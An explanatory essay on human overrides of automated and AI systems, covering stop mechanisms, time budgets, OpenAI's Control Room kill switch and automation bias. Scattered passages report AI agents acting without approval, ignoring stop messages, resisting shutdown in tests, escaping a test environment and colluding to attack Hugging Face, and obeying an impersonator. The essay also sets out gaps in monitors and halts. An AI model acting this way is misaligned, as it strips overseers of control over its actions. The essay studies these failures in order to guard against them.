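# The human override as a safety control: why operators hesitate to stop AI systems and how organisations make stopping safe

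## What a human override is and what must go right for it to work

A human override is a person's power to halt, change or reverse what an automated system is doing or has produced. Examples include the red button on a factory press, the switch that disconnects an aircraft's autopilot, and the control an engineer uses to shut down an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by running code or using websites. Regulators and AI companies often treat the override as a safety control in its own right, on the reasoning that a person can stop the machine if it goes wrong. But that requires much more than a working switch, as is easiest to see on a machine far simpler than any AI system.

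Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of a moving escalator at Davis subway station in Somerville, near Boston. His clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. The escalator had marked stop buttons at the top and bottom. Over the next 22 minutes, more than a dozen people passed him and two of them briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed either button, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which summarises investigations by NBC Boston and the Boston Globe. An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the subway, stopped the escalator at 5:21. By then McCluskey had no pulse, and he died ten days later.

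The reports differ on the emergency call. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) says a passer-by phoned 911 after roughly 18 minutes, whereas Infobae says nobody had contacted the emergency services by the time the employee arrived. Staff inspected the escalator, found no technical fault and returned it to service.

It is not known why nobody pressed the button. Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026) reports that Instagram users who had seen the video decided the riders did not care, while a local woman who organised a vigil told Cambridge Day that she saw "deep confusion" in them. Both are interpretations of the footage, which supports only the narrower conclusion that the two riders who stopped to help had noticed a person in trouble. It cannot show whether they understood that the moving steps were holding him, whether they had seen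 the button, or whether they knew that a passenger may use it. Missing any one of these would have been enough to keep the escalator running.

The law professor Oren Perez (2026) begins *The Law of Stop* with this escalator because he regards it as the easy case, in which the hazard is clear, pressing the button takes no expertise or permission, and stopping is generally safe. The hazard may be less obvious to someone walking down the staircase alongside than it is in a case report. But if a stop can fail to happen even here, a working button that anyone may press does not guarantee a stop anywhere.

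Other entrapments went better. In June 2026 passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had caught someone's loose clothing, and the person was uninjured, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). At the end of July, after the MBTA had begun broadcasting announcements about its stop buttons, the same Davis escalator trapped a second rider. This time the person ahead pressed the button, after about two minutes according to Perez. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports a hand injury. The announcements may have helped, and so may having another rider directly in front, but one case before the announcements and one after are too few to separate the two effects. Perez also cites a 2020 study of CCTV footage by Philpot and colleagues, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.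 Conflicts differ from entrapments, but the finding is a reason not to treat the February morning as typical.

### Overrides, approvals and fallbacks

Several arrangements are called human control, and they fail in different ways. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's supplier invoices. Its operator, the person in a position to watch the system and intervene, can halt it. She can also redirect it, which means changing its task, limits or output without shutting it down. For example, she might cap each payment, or take one supplier off the list while the rest are still paid. An emergency stop is a fast halt that takes priority over everything else. The international machinery standard ISO 13850, which Perez quotes, requires an emergency stop to start from "a single human action" and override all the machine's other functions.

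An override differs from prior approval in what happens when the person does nothing because she is tired, busy or at lunch. Under prior approval, the agent proposes a payment and waits for her to agree, so invoices pile up. Under an override, the agent pays unless she steps in, so mistaken payments go out along with the correct ones.

Designers of such systems usually describe this as a contrast between a human *in the loop*, who approves each action, and a human *on the loop*, who watches and can step in. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, legal scholars whose work Perez discusses, use "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone able to intervene in an individual decision. Their definition includes many people whom engineers would describe as on the loop. Perez also describes a wider scale of autonomy, which runs from tools that only propose an action, through systems that hand back control when they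 meet something unexpected, to systems that run continuously with a human override as the only check. The more autonomy an agent has on this scale, the more its safety depends on a person noticing a problem rather than on the agent asking for approval.

A manual fallback is a way to get the work done without the system. It is not strictly an override, but it largely determines whether using one is practical. If a clerk can pay the urgent invoices by hand, halting the agent means an evening of extra work. At the opposite extreme, in one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an AI agent in charge of energy allocation diverts power to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The override stops the agent, but the plants take several days to regain capacity, and the population has nothing else to drink in the meantime.

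*Human oversight* is a wider term than any of these. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Intervening here includes correcting an output or halting a process, but also flagging a case, escalating a decision or retraining the model. An auditor who reports a run of bad payments a month after they were made has therefore intervened without overriding anything.

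An override can fail in two ways. A *missed stop* happens when someone should have halted the system but nobody did, or somebody did so too late. The stop at 5:21 at Davis station was a missed stop because it came too late, even though the button worked. A *needless stop* is a halt that turns out not to have been required. Perez calls these failures non-activation and wrongful activation. Needless stops can also injure people, since an escalator that stops suddenly can throw its riders. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised for fear that pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and fatally strangled the rider.

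A stop can be judged needless only in hindsight, so an operator who halts the agent on good evidence may still have made a needless stop. That judgement can also be hard to make, because investigators can examine the damage from a missed stop but can't see what a halted system would have done next.

### The override as an argument

The claim that an override keeps a system safe is the conclusion of an argument, and the argument has at least six premises:

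1. Somebody can halt or redirect the system before the harm happens.
2. Someone notices that something is wrong.
3. That person judges that what they have noticed justifies a stop.
4. They know that they may make it.
5. They are willing to bear the consequences, which may include lost output, an angry manager and the embarrassment of having been wrong.
6. Their judgement in this case is better than the machine's.

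Gaube and colleagues give a shorter list, in which the capacity to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognise when action is needed and having the control to carry it out. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. Both conditions are necessary, but they don't cover an operator who understands the situation and can reach the button but believes that only her supervisor may press it, or one who knows she may press it but hesitates because of what happened to the last person who did. Perez's scheme does cover authority, as well as what evidence should trigger a stop and whose knowledge counts.

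Rules tend to be most specific about the first premise. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state, in which it can stay halted without causing new harm. Perez reads the Act as leaving open who may order the halt and on what evidence. A company could comply fully with that provision and still know very little about whether anyone would use the button.

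### What the chain is worth

Suppose the invoice agent starts paying suppliers twice one evening, and the money leaves the bank at midnight. How likely is the operator to stop it in time? Nobody has measured the numbers below, which only illustrate how the arithmetic works.

Say there is a 0.95 chance that a halt would take effect before midnight. If it would, there is a 0.7 chance that she spots the duplicates early enough. Having spotted them, she has a 0.6 chance of concluding that a stop is warranted, since the supplier may really have sent two invoices for the same amount, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. If she does reach that conclusion, there is a 0.9 chance that she knows she may halt the agent without asking first. And if she knows it, there is a 0.8 chance that she goes ahead, although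 every other supplier will now be paid late and she will have to explain herself in the morning. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product:

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.29

So an override with no glaring weakness at any step misses the fault about seven times in ten. The table shows how the chance of catching the fault falls with each step, and what the final chance would be if the company made one step perfect and left the others unchanged.

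| Link | Chance, given the links before | Chance that the chain has held so far | Final chance if this link alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The halt takes effect in time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| The operator notices | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| She judges a stop justified | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| She knows she may make it | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| She is willing to | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

A perfect button raises the result from 0.29 to 0.30, while raising the 0.6 for her judgement to 0.9 gives 0.43. Improving a link from *p* to *q* multiplies the whole product by *q*/*p*, so the gain is largest at the weakest link, which was not the button. A long chain can fail often even when every link is good. If five links each hold 90% of the time, the whole chain holds 59% of the time. For the chain to hold 95% of the time, each link has to hold about 99% of the time.

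Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. An operator whose company reprimanded her last month for a needless stop is less willing to make another. She is probably also readier to believe the innocent explanation, which lowers the 0.6 as well. Because conditions in a workplace can affect more than one probability, it would be a mistake to multiply a noticing rate from one workplace by a willingness rate from another.

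Adding more watchers helps less when they tend to fail for the same reasons. If one watcher stops the system 30 per cent of the time, twelve independent watchers should between them stop it almost 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 0.99). But watchers who share a poor view of the hazard, or the same wrong idea of who may press the button, will tend to fail together, so the twelfth adds little. More than a dozen people passed Steven McCluskey. One case that reached the newspapers because it went badly cannot refute a probability, but it does raise the question of whether watchers are independent in practice.

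There are fair objections to this pessimistic calculation. When harm is slow, the operator has more than one chance to stop it, and may catch at ten o'clock what she missed at eight. Some systems can stop themselves before calling a person. And a control that works 29 per cent of the time is still worth having as one layer among several, which is how Gaube and colleagues view human oversight in general. If the agent has ten such evenings a year, the operator rescues about three, and other safeguards, such as the bank's own checks, have to deal with the remaining seven. Problems arise when there are no other safeguards, or when someone has removed them on the ground that a human can always step in. Perez found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the recorded AI incidents he reviewed, which suggests that it would be unwise to count on the human.

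The product assumes an evening on which the agent has gone wrong, so it does not show whether the operator's judgement is better than the machine's. She also works evenings on which the agent is running correctly. If there are 240 of those in a year and she halts the agent on one in twenty, she makes twelve needless stops alongside her three good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a stop and a double payment each cost the company. Needless stops also complicate the most promising improvement in the table, which is raising the 0.6. Giving her better evidence, for instance by showing her the two invoices side by side, can raise it and should reduce needless stops too. Telling her to be more suspicious can also raise it, but she will then halt the agent on more of the good evenings as well as more of the bad ones.

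## Halting a running system safely and in time

Suppose again that an AI agent is paying a company's suppliers twice and that the money leaves the bank at midnight. The operator can save the money only if a halt takes effect before then, and the halt is an improvement only if it does not cause new damage of its own. People can overlook both conditions because software seems easy to switch off. Engineers who build heavy machinery have to plan for both, so their standards are a good place to start.

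### What a halt does to a machine

The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. Category 0 cuts the power at once. A bench grinder stopped this way coasts to rest, and nothing controls how long that takes. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, as when a motor brakes a heavy roll of paper to a standstill and then disconnects. Category 2 also makes a controlled stop but leaves the power on, so that a robot arm can hold a part in mid-air and resume later from the same position.

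An emergency stop may be category 0 or 1 but not category 2, because category 2 leaves the motors powered and the machine can move again. ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, also requires the stop to stay in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The standard treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protection, not a replacement for them.

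Even an escalator has more than one way of stopping. Escalators in Washington had a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), according to Perez. The emergency stop took effect immediately, and this kind of stop can throw riders.

Perez compares the escalator with three harder cases: the process plant, the railway and the AI agent. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance. Sensors and valves bring the plant to a defined state when a measurement crosses a threshold, and engineers commonly arrange them so that a loss of power or signal has the same effect. Because these safety systems run on software, attackers can target them. In 2017, investigators at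 a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware written to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Cutting the power to a running system does not always make it safe. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. Later that night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. The air pressure leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the town centre, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

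Switching off a burning engine was the obvious response, but it removed part of what was holding the train. Canadian and American regulators responded with orders on securing a stationary train, which is a separate problem from stopping one.

Stopping a train also affects people who are not on it, because it blocks the next train. So in current carriages the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform and let people out there. This design is sensible so long as passengers can tell that the alarm has registered. In 2013 a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track.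 At Clapham Common ten years later, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off a train in the same way. An operator who presses stop on an AI agent and sees nothing change may also try something more drastic, so a stop control needs to show that it has worked.

An AI agent can present all of these difficulties at once. It may be halfway through a transaction when it is stopped, and other systems may be waiting for its output. Different companies may run the model, the software that puts it to work, and the servers. According to Perez, each company can stop only its own part. Some models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, so the stop control needs to be somewhere the model cannot alter it.

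The machine categories roughly carry over to agents. Revoking all of an agent's passwords and keys is like cutting the power. Letting the agent finish or reverse a payment in progress before revoking its keys is like a controlled stop. Pausing the agent with its memory intact resembles category 2 and has the same drawback, that it can start again.

### The time budget

A stop prevents the harm only if

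detection + decision + action + halting < time to harm,

where the clock starts when the fault begins. Detection lasts until a person or a monitor raises the alarm, and decision until someone concludes that a stop is warranted. Action is the time it takes to reach and operate the control. Halting is the time between operating the control and the system actually coming to rest.

Suppose the invoice agent goes wrong at eight in the evening, 240 minutes before the bank releases payments at midnight. The operator looks at the ledger at ten, spends 45 minutes comparing invoices, and needs ten more to find the right control panel and log in. Halting the agent takes one minute. She has used 176 minutes and has 64 to spare. Looking at the ledger at nine would have saved her sixty minutes, compared with one minute for an instant switch. If the bank released payments every hour, the first wrong payments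 would have gone out before she looked at the ledger.

Railways faced this constraint early. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, the guard of a broken-down train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail, which the next train would set off, warning its driver. At three miles an hour the walk takes fifteen minutes, while a train at sixty miles an hour covers the same distance in 45 seconds. Faster trains needed more room to brake, so the guard had to walk further in less time. Railways eventually turned to radio, lineside telephones and a wire that the crew can clip across the two rails, which sets the signals behind the train to danger without anyone having to decide.

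OpenAI has published most of the figures for the time budget of its own research systems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of the company's monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Control Room, a stop system OpenAI announced in November 2026, halts the model's output within 35 seconds of receiving the order. The company gives no separate figure for sending the order. The other steps add up to 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and Control Room accounts for about 1 per cent of that.

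The table compares this budget with three ways of shortening it. The figures for these alternatives are calculated from OpenAI's limits, and the company has not tested them.

| Arrangement | Alert | Decision while the model runs | Halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published limits | 30 min | 30 min | 35 s | 60 min 35 s |
| Instant switch | 30 min | 30 min | 0 s | 60 min |
| Alert in half the time | 15 min | 30 min | 35 s | 45 min 35 s |
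| Halt at the alert, decide afterwards | 30 min | 0 min | 35 s | 30 min 35 s |

The approach in the last row saves the most because the half-hour investigation still happens, but with the model halted. It also means halting for every false alarm, which is tolerable only if a halt causes little disruption.

These limits are targets, and real cases can be faster or much slower. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about twelve minutes after an incident in a training run, and a reviewer acknowledged it some three minutes later, but staff stopped the run only about two and a half hours after the alert, according to CIOL, an Indian technology site. The 30 minutes allowed for an alert also start only when the monitoring detects something. An AI reviewer examines the company's most advanced training runs at the end of each turn, and OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30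 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Even with those checks, an action that falls just after one could run for almost half an hour before the 30-minute limit starts.

Whether an hour is quick enough depends on how soon the system could cause harm. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the records of the incident with new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the breakout and more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An hour would have been quick enough in that case. But OpenAI already knew how the incident had unfolded when it ran the test,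 and the next one may move faster.

In financial markets, there can be very little time to stop a faulty system. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital began using new software on the system that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in a 2013 order against the firm. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which left an old, disused function in place there. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without end. In about 45 minutes the firm made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

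Knight's staff knew quite soon that something was wrong, but they had no procedure for such an event and searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there too. In terms of the budget, they spent the decision time on diagnosis, then tried to redirect the system before they understood what it was doing.

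The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, even if someone had ordered a halt through a mechanism as quick as Control Room, the firm would have lost around $6 million during the 35 seconds it took. When harm accumulates this fast, most of the protection has to be in place beforehand. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a control at the last point before the market, such as one comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Perez makes a similar point about trains. No rule can shorten a train's braking distance at a given speed, but a speed limit can keep that distance short enough. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a cap on each evening's total or an overnight delay before the bank releases the money. Either lengthens the time to harm, so the operator does not have to act faster.

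### How Control Room halts a job

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026. It covers the company's research work, such as training experiments, evaluations and data processing, where many teams run their own programs and change them often. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* describe the same sequence:

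1. Before a job starts, its program requests a unique job identifier from Control Room. A job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, its program sends a request, with the identifier attached, to the inference engine. This is the software that runs the model on the company's processors.
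3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if it may.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or one of the monitoring systems sends Control Room a termination order with that identifier. Control Room records the job as terminated.
5. The engines then refuse every further request from that job.

The 35 seconds come from the third step. The system handles so many requests that it uses a cache, a store of recent answers that saves looking each one up again. A permission stored just before the stop order can therefore still work briefly after it. OpenAI has said that it is working to eliminate the delay. That would matter for harms that happen within seconds, but it would barely shorten the total response time when people still need half an hour to decide.

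The designers put the check in the engine because they could not rely on the jobs to stop themselves. Research programs have bugs, and a safety function that every team has to write for itself will be missing or broken somewhere. Engines are fewer and more uniform than research programs. The arrangement depends on every request passing through an engine that performs the check, and OpenAI continuously runs automated searches for engines that do not.

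If Control Room goes down, the engines deny all requests until it is working again, which engineers call *fail-closed* behaviour. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules worked on the same principle, since a driver who had run over a warning charge and then received no further signal had to treat the silence as a danger signal. A fault in Control Room therefore halts every research job that depends on it, including the harmless ones, which mostly means lost time. The same rule would be reckless in a system that balances a power grid or doses a patient, where denying every request could be the most dangerous response.

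### What a halt leaves running

Control Room cuts a job off from the model. CIOL points out that the job's own program may keep running, although it can get no more output from the model through the controlled engines. If the program has already started a script that the model wrote to delete old files every hour, that script can keep running without the model. The stop also does not recall an email, reverse a payment or restore a deleted record. Perez describes the general problem as one of sequence, in which a clean stop has to deal in turn with each scheduled task and each instruction already sent. The operator needs a list of these, and is unlikely to have one unless the system kept a log while it was running.

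Control Room also cannot stop what nobody has detected, and it does not prevent a model from attempting something risky, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* observes. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. The 35-second figure therefore measures the mechanism's speed but gives very little evidence of how well the company uses it.

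Control Room does not cover agents that companies build themselves on OpenAI's models, and what can be stopped in those agents depends on a technical choice few managers will have heard of. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, describes three cases. If requests carry enough information for OpenAI to recognise the next step of the same conversation, the monitoring can block further execution. If requests pass through the same interface without that information, the monitoring can alert the customer but does not stop anything. It does not cover requests through an older interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks still apply. Of two companies with nearly identical agents, one could therefore have an automatic stop and the other only an alert that somebody must read and act on.

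### Stops typed as messages

Many users will try to stop an agent by telling it to stop. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how this failed for her. She had asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox it would delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting them without waiting. She sent several messages from her phone ordering it to stop, and it carried on until she rushed to the computer it was running on and shut it down there.

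A typed message is more text for the model to process, and it halts nothing unless the model or the program around it acts on it. Perez notes that the model only produces output, while the surrounding program sends the email or deletes the file. That program is ordinary software, so someone can stop it by closing an account, cutting a connection or revoking a key, whatever the model writes. Yue ended the deletions by stopping the program.

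Typed orders can also stop an agent when they shouldn't. In another case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its own files and handed over its administrator rights at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop control therefore has to check who is using it, as well as work for the right person. An escalator's stop button doesn't need this check because anyone nearby may press it, but physical distance doesn't limit who can send instructions to an agent over the internet.

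### Brief interventions that are easy to resume

People will be slow to use a control that can only halt everything. If the invoice operator's one button stops all payments, she will want to be fairly sure before she presses it, because a mistake means paying every supplier late. So she gathers evidence while duplicate payments go out. If she could instead hold one supplier's payments for ten minutes, a mistake would do almost no harm and she could act on a hunch.

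Schmidt and Herrmann proposed designing automated systems around intervention, which temporarily changes what a system does without shutting it down or permanently altering it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, develops the idea with the example of a car that parks itself. The driver can pause the car until a group of small children has passed, steer it herself for a moment to keep it off the unprotected ground around a tree, or leave it in control but tell it to change direction a little sooner this time. Further levels of intervention include trying out a changed setting to see what it does, setting a change in advance for a later period, and adjusting several connected processes at once.

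The same scheme covers decisions as well as movement. In a warehouse where an AI system reorders stock, a manager can change the quantity on one order and leave the rest alone. In a factory where a system warns that a pump is about to fail, an operator might keep the pump running with a spare ready and watch what happens. She could also raise the alarm threshold and check whether the system would still have caught past failures. Both tests help her learn, at little risk, how far to trust the warnings.

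Herrmann's interventions end by themselves, after a set time or a particular event, so that nobody can forget to switch the system back on. ISO 13850 instead requires a stop that holds until a person resets it. Each suits a different situation. A car waiting for children to pass can safely move off when they have gone, but an agent suspected of paying the wrong people should stay halted until someone has looked at it. Herrmann uses examples to argue for building systems that make intervention easy. This seems likely to make people step in sooner, but the paper does not measure whether it does.

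OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended internal access to a model designed for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that earlier evaluations had not caught. In the summer of 2026, before restoring limited access, the company added a monitor that follows each session from start to finish. According to OpenAI, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. The company then replayed a small set of earlier sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay tested how well the monitor detects unwanted actions, but not how carefully users review a session before letting it continue.

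A partial stop can be too narrow. Holding one supplier's payments does not contain a fault that affects all suppliers, and it may leave the operator feeling that she has dealt with the problem. Some systems also cannot easily be paused. A chemical reactor, for example, cannot wait ten minutes while somebody checks a reading. The full sequenced shutdown has to remain available for such systems, and the smaller interventions should not make it harder to reach.

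### Stop drills

An organisation that has never deliberately stopped its agent does not know how long each step of stopping it takes. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. According to the article, no agent should have access to an organisation's systems until it has passed this drill. Checking access matters because an agent may report that it has stopped while still holding working keys, and a forgotten key is much easier to find in a drill than during an incident.

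The article also calls for testing agents together. In OpenAI's July incident, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Stopping one would not have shown whether the others would stop too. A company whose invoice agent hands tasks to a second agent should therefore halt the first and check whether the second keeps making payments.

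A drill that begins with the order to stop measures only the last stage, the halt itself. To measure the earlier stages, someone has to plant a harmless fault, such as a duplicate invoice from a test supplier, and time how long staff take to notice it, decide to stop the system and find the control. It is also worth continuing the drill for an hour or two after the halt, with a clerk paying urgent invoices by hand. This shows operators that the company can manage for that long without the agent, and how much extra work stopping it would create for their colleagues.

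## Noticing that automated output is wrong

The invoice operator in the earlier example saw the duplicate payments when she opened the ledger at ten. On another evening she might not have opened it, because the agent had been right for months. She might have opened it and scrolled past the duplicates without noticing them, or noticed two payments to one supplier and assumed there was a reason for both. In each case the duplicates would be paid, and an investigator would find only that she failed to act. But a reminder to open the ledger would help only in the first case.

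An operator who leaves the ledger closed because the system has been reliable so far is showing automation complacency. One who sees the duplicates but assumes that the agent had a reason for them is showing automation bias. Psychologists describe scrolling past the duplicates without noticing them as "looking but not seeing". Many researchers call all three "automation bias", and most experiments record only whether a person went along with a wrong output.

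### Separating the three failures

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a way to distinguish failing to check an automated diagnosis from checking it without taking in the evidence. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to repair it. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds, and the computer recorded which gauges each student opened. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the gauges had shown.

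Of 88 students, 11 accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the gauges they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the gauges contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

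Eleven cases is a small sample, and the gauges clearly contradicted the aid. People probably accept the machine's answer more often when the evidence is less clear. Still, an earlier experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. In that experiment, 18 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every gauge they needed. Students who caught the error spent longer on each gauge once the readings stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual speed. So a log showing that the invoice operator opened both invoices does not establish that she compared them.

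Institutions can also trust a machine over the evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the British Post Office as its standard example. The Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run its local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was wrong.

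### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why the people left to monitor automated systems are badly placed to do it. The paper is mainly about process plants, where computers had taken over routine control. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate as much as possible, leaving operators to check the automation and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators therefore get the rare, difficult cases but have lost the routine work that would have prepared them.

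Operators lose manual skill when they don't practise it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own handling. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had gained by running them by hand and that their successors would never acquire.

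An operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over because of a sudden fault does not have that time.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies from the 1950s to conclude that even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour to something on which very little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to monitor the system, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

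Bainbridge's most awkward point for AI is that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do, and then gives a person the "impossible task" of checking those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than that person can follow, they can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Manzey and colleagues partly support the argument about skills. Students whose aid carried out the repairs itself did not get better at stabilising the system by hand, unlike students who had to do more of the work, but their ability to diagnose faults held up. The sessions lasted hours, whereas skills at work decay over months and years, so the experiment probably understates the loss. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice on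 the job.

### Students, pilots and drivers

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and prompted them to act. The experimenters told everyone that the instruments were completely reliable, and told the aided group that the computer was very reliable but not infallible. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that when the instruments showed an event but the computer gave no prompt, the aided students missed it 41% of the time, against 3% for students with instruments alone. When the computer prompted a wrong action, the aided students responded incorrectly about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted the prompt.

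These figures cover only the occasions when the computer failed, so they do not show that people do better without one. When Manzey's aid worked properly, it made students faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. But the Skitka experiment shows that warning people about a machine's mistakes is not enough to make them check it.

Professional pilots did no better. During simulated flights, the researchers made the cockpit display show a false message about an engine fire. They had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Almost all of the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough reason to do so.

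Experiments with automated cars can test attention and understanding separately. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, after which the vehicle in front changed lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

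Victor and colleagues think these drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle. If so, the problem was closer to trust in the machine than to inattention, although eye-tracking data can't rule out that some drivers looked without seeing. Either way, a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road does not measure whether they are ready to act. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), a follow-up using 54 of the drivers, linked three patterns of behaviour during the uneventful half hour to crashing at the end, so it may be possible to identify an unready supervisor before an emergency.

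More recent work suggests that supervising also delays the drivers who do respond. In the 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising a car that steered and controlled its own speed made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when driving manually, and came closer in time to a collision. Most of those driving manually had acted before the hazard fully developed.

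### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The woman Uber employed to supervise the car had been operating it for about 19 minutes.

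The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, according to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*. The software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or an unknown object, and it did not predict that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

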